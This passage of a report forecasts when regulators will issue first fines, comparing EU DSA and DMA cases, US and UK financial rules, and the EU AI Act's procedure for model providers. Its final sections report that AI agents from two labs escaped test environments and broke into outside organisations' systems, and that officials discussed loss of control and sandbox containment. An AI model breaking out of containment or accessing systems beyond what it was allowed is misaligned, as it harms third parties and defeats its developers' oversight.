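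Article 29 of the DMA sets a non-binding target for the Commission to decide a case within 12 months of opening it. The Apple and Meta decisions missed the target by 29 days, and the Google decisions took more than twice the target time.

The search case was probably harder than the others. Google had to change how it displays many kinds of results, and a change that helps a hotel comparison site may hurt hotels. But that difficulty does not explain the delay in the Google Play case, which concerned the same duty as Apple's App Store case. The two companies' rules differed, and the Commission had to judge what fee Google could fairly charge, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain an extra 456 days.

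Part of the delay in the Google case came before the preliminary findings. The Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings on steering in June 2024 and Meta its findings on 1 July, about three months after opening the cases. It sent Google its findings on 19 March 2025, almost a year after opening that case. The Commission then took another 491 days to reach a decision on Google, compared with about 300 for Apple and Meta.

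The Commission attributes some progress in the Google cases to "constructive dialogue". While the cases were open, Google proposed and began testing changes to its search pages, and rolled out new terms for developers. Checking such proposals takes time, and the prospect of a solution gives officials a reason to wait. Yet the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) describes the talks with those two companies as extensive too, so dialogue alone cannot explain the difference. The Commission announced both Google decisions together, which suggests the simpler case may have waited for the harder one.

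The DMA has another procedure that has run on time. In specification proceedings, the Commission tells a gatekeeper what it must do to comply, without accusing it of a breach or seeking a fine. The Commission opened two against Apple on 19 September 2024 and finished both in exactly six months. It opened two against Google in January 2026, again aiming to finish in six months, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* records for the one on search data. The Commission announced the results of both on 16 July in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). One set of measures gives competing AI services equal access to features of Android devices. So the Commission can meet a six-month target in a technically difficult field when it does not have to prove a breach and defend a fine.

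### Pressure from Washington

Most gatekeepers are American, and the US government has treated European fines on them as a trade dispute. In September 2025 President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law. Less than three weeks after the X fine, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a commissioner, from entering the United States. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) describes the DSA as under "fierce attack" in the United States. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890 million fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that when the Commission fined Google in July 2026, the US government was preparing new tariffs to replace expiring ones.

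It is reasonable to suspect that the Commission delayed some decisions because of this pressure, since the commissioners who decide on fines are also responsible for trade relations with the United States. But the pressure has not stopped the fines. The Commission fined Apple and Meta three weeks after Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, and all four DMA fines so far have gone to American companies.

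If American pressure were the main cause of delay, cases against Chinese companies should move faster. The Temu case did, taking 574 days compared with X's 718. But AliExpress waited longer than X, and TikTok, under investigation since 19 February 2024, had still not been fined by 6 December 2026, 1,021 days later. The sample is tiny and each company's case is different, so the comparison cannot rule out that American pressure delayed a particular decision by several months. It does suggest that the Commission's procedure is slow whatever the company's nationality.

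Trade pressure could also reduce the size of a fine, which would be even harder to detect because officials have wide discretion over the amount and outsiders cannot see what they would have chosen otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so a forecaster should allow for some delay in their cases beyond the normal length of the procedure, but should be wary of treating political pressure as a reason to expect no fine.

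### Cases without a fine, and a list of opening dates

Some of the slowest cases are still open, and Meta's is the clearest example. The Commission opened proceedings over Facebook and Instagram on 30 April 2024, six months before it opened the Temu case. It did not issue preliminary findings on scam advertising until 3 December 2026, 947 days later. None of the seven completed cases took that long to reach a fine.

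According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the two platforms have displayed scam advertisements billions of times in the EU. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures who seemed to recommend investments. The Commission believes that Meta underestimated the risk, failed to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It based these findings partly on complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

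In the three DSA cases that ended in fines, the Commission issued its decision 304 to 511 days after the relevant preliminary findings. At that pace, any fine on Meta over scam advertising would come between October 2027 and late April 2028. The time a company gets to reply is therefore a poor guide to when a fine will come.

On the same day, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported a separate requirement for Facebook and Instagram. The headline mentions no fine.

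Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, also sees the Commission shifting its attention to children's safety and to features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The cases against Snapchat and four pornography sites concern children's safety, as do parts of the cases against TikTok and Meta. These breaches are harder to settle than a faulty advertising archive because the features involved are central to how some of the companies make money.

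Two DSA developments concern AI products. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into X over its AI chatbot, Grok, after users had generated sexualised images of real people. The register listed no preliminary findings in that case by 6 November, 284 days later. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The strictest DSA duties begin four months after a company receives its designation, so OpenAI will soon be exposed to DSA fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the cap for model providers under the AI Act.

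The table lists the proceedings that could or did lead to a fine. It leaves out specification proceedings and investigations into whether a company is a gatekeeper. The days run from the opening of proceedings to the stated decision.

| Law | Company and subject | Opened | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | X: illegal content, checkmarks, advertising archive, data access | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 (718 days); other parts open |
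| DSA | TikTok: child safety, advertising archive, data access | 19 February 2024 | Commitments on the archive, 5 December 2025; no fine |
| DSA | AliExpress: illegal products and other duties | 14 March 2024 | Commitments, 18 June 2025; €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 (858 days) |
| DSA | TikTok Lite: rewards for watching | 22 April 2024 | Commitments, 5 August 2024 (105 days) |
| DSA | Meta: scam advertising and other duties | 30 April 2024 | Preliminary findings; no fine |
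| DSA | Meta: child safety | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary findings; no fine |
| DSA | Temu: illegal products | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 (574 days) |
| DSA | TikTok: elections | 17 December 2024 | No fine |
| DSA | Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos: child safety (four cases) | 27 May 2025 | Preliminary findings, March 2026; no fine |
| DSA | X: Grok | 26 January 2026 | No fine |
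| DSA | Shein: illegal products, addictive design | 17 February 2026 | No fine |
| DSA | Snapchat: child safety | 26 March 2026 | No fine |
| DSA | Booking.com | 21 October 2026 | No fine |
| DMA | Apple: steering | 25 March 2024 | €500 million fine, 23 April 2025 (394 days) |
| DMA | Meta: consent or pay | 25 March 2024 | €200 million fine, 23 April 2025 (394 days) |
| DMA | Apple: browser choice and defaults | 25 March 2024 | Closed without a fine, 23 April 2025 (394 days) |
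| DMA | Google: search ranking | 25 March 2024 | €460 million fine, 23 July 2026 (850 days) |
| DMA | Google: steering | 25 March 2024 | €430 million fine, 23 July 2026 (850 days) |
| DMA | Apple: terms for rival app stores | 24 June 2024 | Preliminary findings, April 2025; no fine known |
| DMA | Google: ranking of news publishers | 13 November 2025 | No fine known |

The Commission opened eight of its 16 DSA proceedings before the end of 2024. Three of those eight have led to fines, one ended in commitments alone, and four have produced no fine after almost two years or more. The Commission opened the four pornography cases together and is pursuing the same concerns in each, so counting them separately would give too much weight to what may be a single decision.

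### Small shares of turnover

The fines were large but far below the legal caps, which under the DMA are 10% of turnover. The Commission's announcement on Google doesn't give the fines as a share of turnover, but company accounts allow a rough calculation. Associated Press' *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025) puts Apple's fine at $571 million, about 0.15% of its $391 billion in sales in the 2024 financial year. Meta's fine was about 0.14% of its 2024 revenue, and Google's two fines together were roughly 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

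In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi called the fines "admittedly low" and doubted that they would change the companies' behaviour. The order to stop the breach may matter more to a company than the fine. Google had 60 days to comply with the decisions or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, many times what it had been fined. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would offer European users a version with less personalised advertising, although it was still contesting its fine.

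The fines that the Commission has actually imposed, measured as shares of turnover, are therefore a better starting point for forecasting a first fine than the caps. Those shares need adjusting for the breach and for the AI Act's lower cap.

### What the courts have said

Apple and Meta are appealing their fines, according to Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report*. No court is known to have ruled on any of the seven fines, so it is uncertain whether courts will accept the Commission's methods for proving a breach and setting the amount.

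Most of the rulings so far concern whether the strict rules apply to a company at all, and the Commission has done well in these cases. Peers records that the EU's General Court, which hears such challenges first, rejected Zalando's case against its designation as a very large platform in September 2025. Amazon lost a similar case, and both companies have appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In October 2026 the General Court also dismissed a challenge by Stripchat, which had pursued its case even though the Commission had already dropped the designation. Under the DMA, ByteDance lost its challenge to its gatekeeper status and appealed.

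Companies have rarely managed to suspend their duties while their court challenges are pending. Amazon won a temporary order that delayed publication of information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. Judges also refused similar requests from pornography companies. A model provider that challenges its obligations under the AI Act should not count on a court to pause enforcement during the years a case can take.

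However, the Commission has lost on procedure. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for DSA supervision, because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court did not dispute that the companies owed a fee, and gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake.

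## Financial regulation: first cases under new rules in the United States and Britain

The seven fines all came from the European Commission, so we can't tell from them how much of the wait is due to the Commission and how much to the laws being new. Financial regulation helps to separate the two because several agencies enforce rules on banks and investment firms, and some already had inspectors when a new rule arrived.

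The table lists six new rules and one new agency, ordered by how quickly the first case followed. Each lag runs from the application date, which American regulators call the compliance date.

| Rule or agency | Application date | First action | Target and ground | Penalty | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing rule (US) | 4 November 2022 | 21 August 2023 | Titan: misleading performance figures | $850,000 | 290 days |
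| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (US) | 21 July 2011 (opening) | 18 July 2012 | Capital One: deceptive selling | $25 million | 363 days |
| Form CRS (US) | 30 June 2020 | 26 July 2021 | 27 small firms: missing document | $910,092 in total | 391 days |
| Volcker Rule (US) | 21 July 2015 | 20 April 2017 | Deutsche Bank: weak compliance programme | $19.7 million | 639 days |
| Spoofing ban (US) | by 8 August 2011 | 22 July 2013 | Panther and its owner: fake orders | $1.4 million | at least 714 days |
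| Regulation Best Interest (US) | 30 June 2020 | 16 June 2022 (charges only) | Western International Securities: unsuitable bonds | none at that stage | 716 days to charges |
| Senior managers regime (UK) | March 2016 | May 2018 | Jes Staley: pursuing a whistleblower | £642,430 | about 26 months |

The median lag is the Volcker Rule's 639 days, or about 21 months. A penalty came within a year in only two of the seven cases, and in one of those it came three days before the year was up. The Commission took about 27 months to issue its first DSA fine and just over 13 to issue its first DMA fines, so it is not unusually slow by this standard.

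The list is biased towards rules that were enforced quickly. Lawyers and journalists write about a first case when it happens, but nobody announces that a rule has gone five years without one. The list therefore omits rules that regulators have never enforced, which would be censored cases with long lags. The true median lag for new financial rules is almost certainly longer than 21 months.

Two of the cases were also less novel than they look. Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank received in June 2016. The FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined him, described this as their first case under the senior managers regime, which makes senior bankers personally answerable for their conduct. But the duty he breached, to act with due skill, care and diligence, had existed in much the same form long before the regime,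 as Mondaq points out. Capital One's offence, deceiving customers, was not new either.

### The marketing rule: a first penalty in under ten months

The marketing rule governs how investment advisers advertise. An adviser may show hypothetical performance, meaning returns that no client earned, only if it has policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the intended audience. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, adopted the rule in December 2020 to replace older ones on advertising and paid referrals, so its staff already knew the subject. Firms had more than 22 months to prepare.

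The SEC started preparing its first cases before the rule applied. Its *Examinations Focused on the New Investment Adviser Marketing Rule* (2022) appeared 46 days before the application date and set out what inspectors would look at. The law firm Proskauer found such prominent advance notice unusual. The inspectors then checked many firms for the same few problems, and according to the Hedge Fund Law Report, this sweep led to multiple referrals to the SEC's enforcement staff.

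Titan, an adviser that sells investments through a mobile app, was the first to pay. The SEC (2023) found that Titan had advertised "annualized" returns as high as 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that the returns from its first three weeks would continue for a year. If Titan compounded the returns, a gain of about 21% over those weeks would produce that figure. Titan also lacked the required policies. It paid a penalty of $850,000 and gave up another $192,454 in profits and interest.

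The 290-day lag is an uncertain guide, because Titan's misleading statements ran from August 2021 to October 2022, ending before the application date. The SEC did not explain in its announcement why the amended rule already covered them. The sweep is probably a better guide, since it covered what firms did after that date. On 11 September 2023, 311 days after the application date, the SEC charged nine advisers that had put hypothetical performance on their public websites without the required policies. They paid between $50,000 and $175,000 each, according to InvestmentNews' *Nine RIA firms fined $850K by SEC for marketing rule violations* (2023). The total was $850,000, the same as Titan's penalty.

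An official could prove most of this breach without visiting the firm, by checking its website and asking for its written policies. The SEC did not have to show that any investor had lost money.

In a second round in April 2024, five advisers paid a total of $200,000 for the same breach. According to the SEC (2024), four of them paid only $20,000 to $30,000 each because they had begun to correct the problem before the SEC contacted them. In the third round, in September 2024, the SEC moved on to untrue or unsubstantiated claims and testimonials without the required disclosures. SEC Compliance Consultants' *Nine Advisers Face $1.24 Million Fallout from SEC’s Marketing Rule Sweep* connects the timing to the end of the SEC's fiscal year on 30 September, when cases tend to increase. Titan's penalty and the first sweep also fell in the last six weeks of a fiscal year, so a forecaster of SEC cases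 should give those weeks extra weight.

### The Volcker Rule: five years before the duty applied

The Volcker Rule generally bars banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) and from owning or sponsoring hedge funds. It was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis. The rule took effect in July 2012, but banks had two more years to conform.

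Five agencies had to agree on the detailed regulations. They finished in December 2013, almost three years and five months after the Act became law, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2013). The same day, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, gave banks an extra year to comply. It later allowed more time for certain older investments in funds but kept 21 July 2015 as the deadline for proprietary trading (Federal Reserve, 2014).

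The first penalty came on 20 April 2017, 81 months after the Act. Banks did not have to stop proprietary trading until 60 of those months had passed. Someone who predicted in 2010 exactly how fast regulators would act, but did not predict the postponements, would still have been wrong by years. The EU's delay of most high-risk AI duties to December 2027 creates the same problem.

On 30 March 2016, Deutsche Bank's co-chief executive gave the Federal Reserve a signed statement, required by the Volcker Rule, that acknowledged weaknesses in the bank's compliance policy. The rule still lets banks hold securities to trade with clients, but only as much as they can reasonably expect clients to want in the near term. The Federal Reserve later found that Deutsche Bank's analysis of that demand was weak, that its internal control staff had not checked the trading desks' methods thoroughly enough, and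 that its monitoring was too poor to detect forbidden trades reliably (Katz and Forster, 2017, *Federal Reserve Board Obtains First Volcker Rule Consent Order*).

Even with this admission, the Federal Reserve took another 386 days to impose the penalty, possibly because it was also preparing a larger case. On the same day, it fined the bank $136.9 million over foreign exchange trading (Federal Reserve, 2017). The Volcker penalty was only about an eighth of the combined total.

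The Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank for an inadequate compliance programme and did not announce any finding that the bank had made forbidden trades. To prove such a trade, officials would have had to distinguish a bet by the bank from stock held for clients, and the bank's poor records made that difficult. Several of the other first cases also concern missing policies or documents, and Temu's fine under the DSA was similarly for a poor risk assessment.

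### One start date, two speeds

On 30 June 2020 two sets of duties began to apply to firms that serve small investors. One requires firms to prepare Form CRS, a short document that explains their services, fees and conflicts of interest, and to file it with the SEC, give it to clients and post it on their websites. The other, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to recommend only what is in the customer's best interest.

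The SEC penalised firms over Form CRS after 391 days. Inspectors could compare the SEC's list of registered firms with the forms it had received, and they found hundreds of firms that had apparently failed to file. On 14 October 2020 they first emailed the investment advisers that the SEC later charged, according to the law firm Sidley (2021). ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams 21 Advisors, 6 BDs Over Form CRS Failures* (2021) quotes the head of inspections saying that a large number of firms "didn't respond to us — at all".

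On 26 July 2021 the SEC announced settlements with 27 firms that had missed the deadline and acted only after two reminders. The penalties ranged from $10,000 to $97,523, with a median of $25,000 (SEC, 2021). Most of the firms that inspectors had identified were not among the 27. A firm that missed the deadline could be penalized, but a penalty was much more likely if it also ignored the regulator.

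The first case under Regulation Best Interest took almost twice as long to reach even the charging stage. The SEC (2022) accused Western International Securities and five of its brokers of selling $13.3 million of risky, unrated bonds to retirees and other small investors. The issuer had described the bonds as suitable only for people with substantial financial resources. The SEC alleged that the brokers did not properly understand the risks and should not have advised at least seven customers to buy. This case also began with an inspection, but the SEC had to examine what individual brokers knew and what individual customers needed.

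Western said it would defend itself. The SEC announced a settlement on 31 July 2024, according to Law360's *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Western International Securities, Inc*. That was 776 days after the charges and more than four years after the regulation began to apply.

Enforcement against spoofing was slow for a related reason. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand. According to the CFTC (2013), which regulates American futures markets, Michael Coscia and his firm Panther used an algorithm to spoof. It placed a small order to sell, then several large orders to buy at rising prices. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand and filled the small order, and the algorithm cancelled the large ones. It then did the same in reverse.

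Honest traders also cancel orders, so the CFTC had to show that Coscia intended to cancel his orders when he placed them. Panther's trading in 18 kinds of futures contract stopped in October 2011, and the CFTC's order against it came 643 days later. The CFTC published guidance on what the ban covered 55 days before that order. Guidance that appears years after a ban took effect can be a sign that the regulator is about to enforce the ban, although one case is weak evidence of a pattern.

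### Inspectors and settlements

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) provides the best evidence for the value of inspectors, because it had no earlier cases of its own to build on. It opened in July 2011 with the power to examine banks, and its examiners soon found that call centres working for Capital One were pressing customers into buying extras such as payment protection. The call centres told some customers that these products would improve their credit scores, and sold them to others who had lost their jobs or become disabled and were not eligible for most of the benefits. In its first public enforcement action, the CFPB ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to two million customers and pay the $25 million penalty.

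The CFPB also had help from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an older banking regulator, which acted against Capital One at the same time and imposed a $35 million penalty. The refunds covered customers who had enrolled since August 2010, almost a year before the CFPB opened, so the agency did not have to wait for a new breach. The AI Act's model rules began to apply only in August 2025, and the AI Office has a much shorter history of conduct to draw on.

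Capital One settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Ifrah Law's *CFPB's First Case*. Titan, the Form CRS firms and the advisers in the first two marketing-rule sweeps settled with the SEC on the same terms. Such a settlement spares the agency a trial and the company an admission that others could use against it. Settling can also reduce the fine substantially. Staley's fine would have been £917,800 if he had not settled early, 43% more than he paid.

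American agencies often announce the charges and the penalty together, as the CFTC did with Panther. The public lag between formal opening and penalty is then zero, although the investigation may have lasted years. These cases therefore can't be compared with the Commission's, which took 394 to 858 days from opening to fine.

A company that settles with the SEC usually pays a penalty, whereas TikTok avoided one under the DSA by making commitments. When companies cooperate, the first American penalty therefore tends to come sooner, but the first European one may come later because those companies are no longer candidates for it.

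In May 2026 the SEC dropped a policy, in place since 1972, that required companies settling with it to promise not to deny the allegations publicly. Companies can still settle without admitting the allegations, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026) explains. A company that cares about its reputation now has one less reason to fight a case instead of settling.

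### False claims about AI under older law

On 18 March 2024 the SEC announced penalties against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or making false claims about their use of AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, had said that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but according to the SEC (2024) it did not have the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

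The SEC did not need an AI law for either case, because American law already prohibited advisers from misleading their clients, and the marketing rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact in advertisements. The SEC only had to compare what the firms said with what their software did, not judge whether the software was safe or fair. Some of Delphia's statements dated from 2019, before most of the public interest in AI developed.

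These penalties, like the Garante's fine on OpenAI, fall outside the dataset, but they matter to a forecast. An agency that can already punish false claims about AI has little need to wait for a new statute, and state attorneys general have used consumer-protection law in the same way. So the first penalty for an AI scandal may well come under an old law while the new one remains unused.

The SEC is still interested in such claims. In October 2026 its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are also looking for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media.

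### How much of this applies to AI laws

The AI Office's first requests for information look a lot like the start of a sweep. They went to more than 30 companies at once, much as SEC inspectors had emailed firms about a missing form. A missing or misleading answer would be a breach that the AI Office could easily prove. Regulators have the same opportunity under AI laws that require companies to publish or file a document. A provider's own account of its risks is similar to Deutsche Bank's signed statement, because the AI Office can use it as evidence against the provider.

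Quick fines are less likely from the AI Office because it supervises far fewer firms than the SEC. The SEC supervises so many that hundreds could miss a single deadline, and it could choose 27 that had ignored two reminders. The AI Office supervises a few dozen companies, many with large legal departments that are unlikely to leave an official letter unanswered. It also has no long-established programme of routine inspections. State and national authorities that enforce AI rules against thousands of ordinary businesses are closer to the SEC's position, if they have the staff.

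The SEC's quick penalties in the table date from 2021 and 2023, and they don't guarantee that it will act as quickly in future. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained about $1.1 billion, a continued decline according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). But it still brings similar cases in large batches. In August 2026 it brought 38 separate actions against entities that allegedly used false filings to pose as genuine investment advisers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). If the SEC counted each action separately, that batch made up about a ninth of the year's total.

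The small advisers also had little reason to resist. A firm facing a $25,000 penalty would probably spend more than that on lawyers if it went to court. OpenAI and Anthropic could face far larger fines, and a finding against them could become the standard for the whole industry. Western's case, which was litigated for two years after the charges, is a more realistic model for them than Titan's.

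## The EU AI Act and the developers of the most powerful models

Article 101 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets it fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model on four grounds:

- breaking the Act's rules on such models
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk
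- denying officials access to a model that they want to evaluate

On every ground, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The first ground is the broadest. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, as the European Commission explained when enforcement began. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model acting outside human control. Anyone can check whether a training summary exists, but to show that a risk assessment was inadequate, officials must first establish what an adequate one would have contained.

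The other three grounds concern how a company behaves towards the regulator, so the Commission could fine a company without proving that its model was dangerous. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

The cap on fines is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

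The cap on a fine depends on the company's turnover in "the preceding financial year". In EU competition law, similar wording normally means the year before the decision. If the courts read Article 101 of the AI Act in the same way, a fast-growing company's cap will rise while its case is open. If its turnover doubled every year, the cap would quadruple during a two-year case.

The Commission may have less leverage after a fine under the AI Act than under the DMA, where Google risked periodic penalty payments if it did not comply within 60 days. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules for setting amounts, but the sentence that grants the Commission its power covers only fines. The Commission could still impose a second fine on a provider that failed to carry out a requested measure.

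### How a case proceeds

The European Commission set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives 10 August as the date the regulation entered into force, eight days after the fining power began.

Officials can evaluate a model before proceedings open. They may ask for its source code, its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and may require the company to switch off logging of the officials' activity. A company could break the access rule without refusing access, either by missing the deadline or by imposing technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

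The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider any ties they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object if it doubts their independence.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that appears to show a breach. Such an order can keep a model off the market, which could cost a provider far more than a fine. The first severe consequence for a provider under the model rules may therefore be an interim order rather than a fine.

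After the Commission sends preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The regulation provides for written observations and does not mention an oral hearing.

The company can see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other people's business secrets removed. The outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can normally see the Commission's evidence unredacted, but they may not show it to the company. They then have a week to ask for further documents in a version the company can read. Anyone who gives the Commission documents voluntarily, as the victim of a hack might, agrees to this kind of access.

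Deciding document by document what is confidential can take a long time, and probably accounts for some of the 304 to 511 days between preliminary findings and fines under the DSA.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if the company breaks binding commitments, if the information behind the decision was incomplete or misleading, or if the risks from the model change significantly. A company could therefore still be fined after its case is closed.

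The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information, request for access to a model, invitation to formal talks or opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case extends it. For a breach that ended on 31 July 2026, for example, the first deadline would be the end of July 2031. A request for information on 14 October 2026 would move it to October 2031, and later steps could extend it as far as July 2036.

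Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for a decision. There isn't even an equivalent of the DMA's 12-month target, which the Commission has missed in every case that ended in a fine. The limitation period is too long to put real pressure on officials, so a forecaster has to estimate how long a case will take from how the Commission has behaved under other laws.

### From August to December 2026

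In August, the AI Office sent more than 30 companies requests about safety, security and how the companies train their models. According to Borak, the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. The Commission's page on the panel lists the subjects as loss of control of models, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the meeting the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In Dublin five days later, she also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

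On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests. Stanciuc dates the requests about these incidents to October. Virkkunen did not name any company, so her remarks could refer to the August requests, later ones or both.

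On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson, however, told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". By 6 December the Commission had announced neither proceedings nor any finding of a breach.

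The spokesperson's statement doesn't contradict Bloomberg's sources, since officials can assess replies while preparing to open a case. The timing is also plausible. Under the DSA, the Commission opened proceedings against X 67 days after its first request, and against Temu after about four months. Mätzler dates the AI Office's first requests to 24 August, 104 days before 6 December. An opening in December or January would be fairly normal for the Commission, and a delay of a few more weeks would be little evidence that it had changed its mind.

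### Does the Act cover testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act does not apply to what happened, because it has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A commercial developer would find it hard to rely on this exemption if the model also served its business.

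Article 2(8) is more useful to the companies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, confirms that this includes work aimed at a product (text published by the Future of Life Institute).

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also quotes him as saying that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that an agent's escape counts as the company putting it into service.

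An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. The exemption ends when someone places a model on the market or puts it into service, and both normally mean supplying it for use. Effects on European customers are not the same as supply. If the Commission relied on this argument alone, Scannell's side would probably have the stronger argument.

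A stronger argument rests on how the companies were already using their models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the incident was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Keeping a model in-house does not necessarily keep it outside the Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

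Weil, another law firm, advises that under the same rule the Act generally does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Whether a model is exempt therefore depends on facts that outsiders don't have. If OpenAI's research model also wrote code for products that the company sells in Europe, for example, the exemption might not cover it. But the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

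Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, has argued in a memo that the Act may apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. A developer that ran a system only in the United States could still fall under the Act if it shared the output with staff in Europe. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, internal or external. But the argument concerns AI systems, such as finished chatbots or agents, and it is less clear how well it applies to the Act's separate rules on models.

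Another sentence in Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition does not easily fit a test that the company meant to keep contained, even if the agent reached the open internet.

The Act also places at least one duty on companies before release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, though this does not imply that they must test it safely.

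Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could make this argument more easily about models already on sale. A provider has to assess the risks of those models regardless of what else it is testing, and an escape during a test may show that it underestimated those risks. The Commission could then cite the break-in as evidence of a breach without having to prove that the test itself was unlawful.

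The dispute is unlikely to stop the Commission from opening proceedings, because the Commission can do so without proving a breach. It matters much more at the end of a case, when a company that has received a large fine can take the question to court. It also gives officials a reason to look for breaches unrelated to testing, just as the Commission fined X over matters other than the illegal content that first prompted its questions.

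### Can the Commission fine conduct from before August 2026?

The Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission could fine model providers. The wording of the rules allows the Commission to fine a provider for a breach that occurred between August 2025 and August 2026, but a court might disagree if the breach ended before the fining power began in August 2026. The Commission has a much stronger case if the breach continued after that date.

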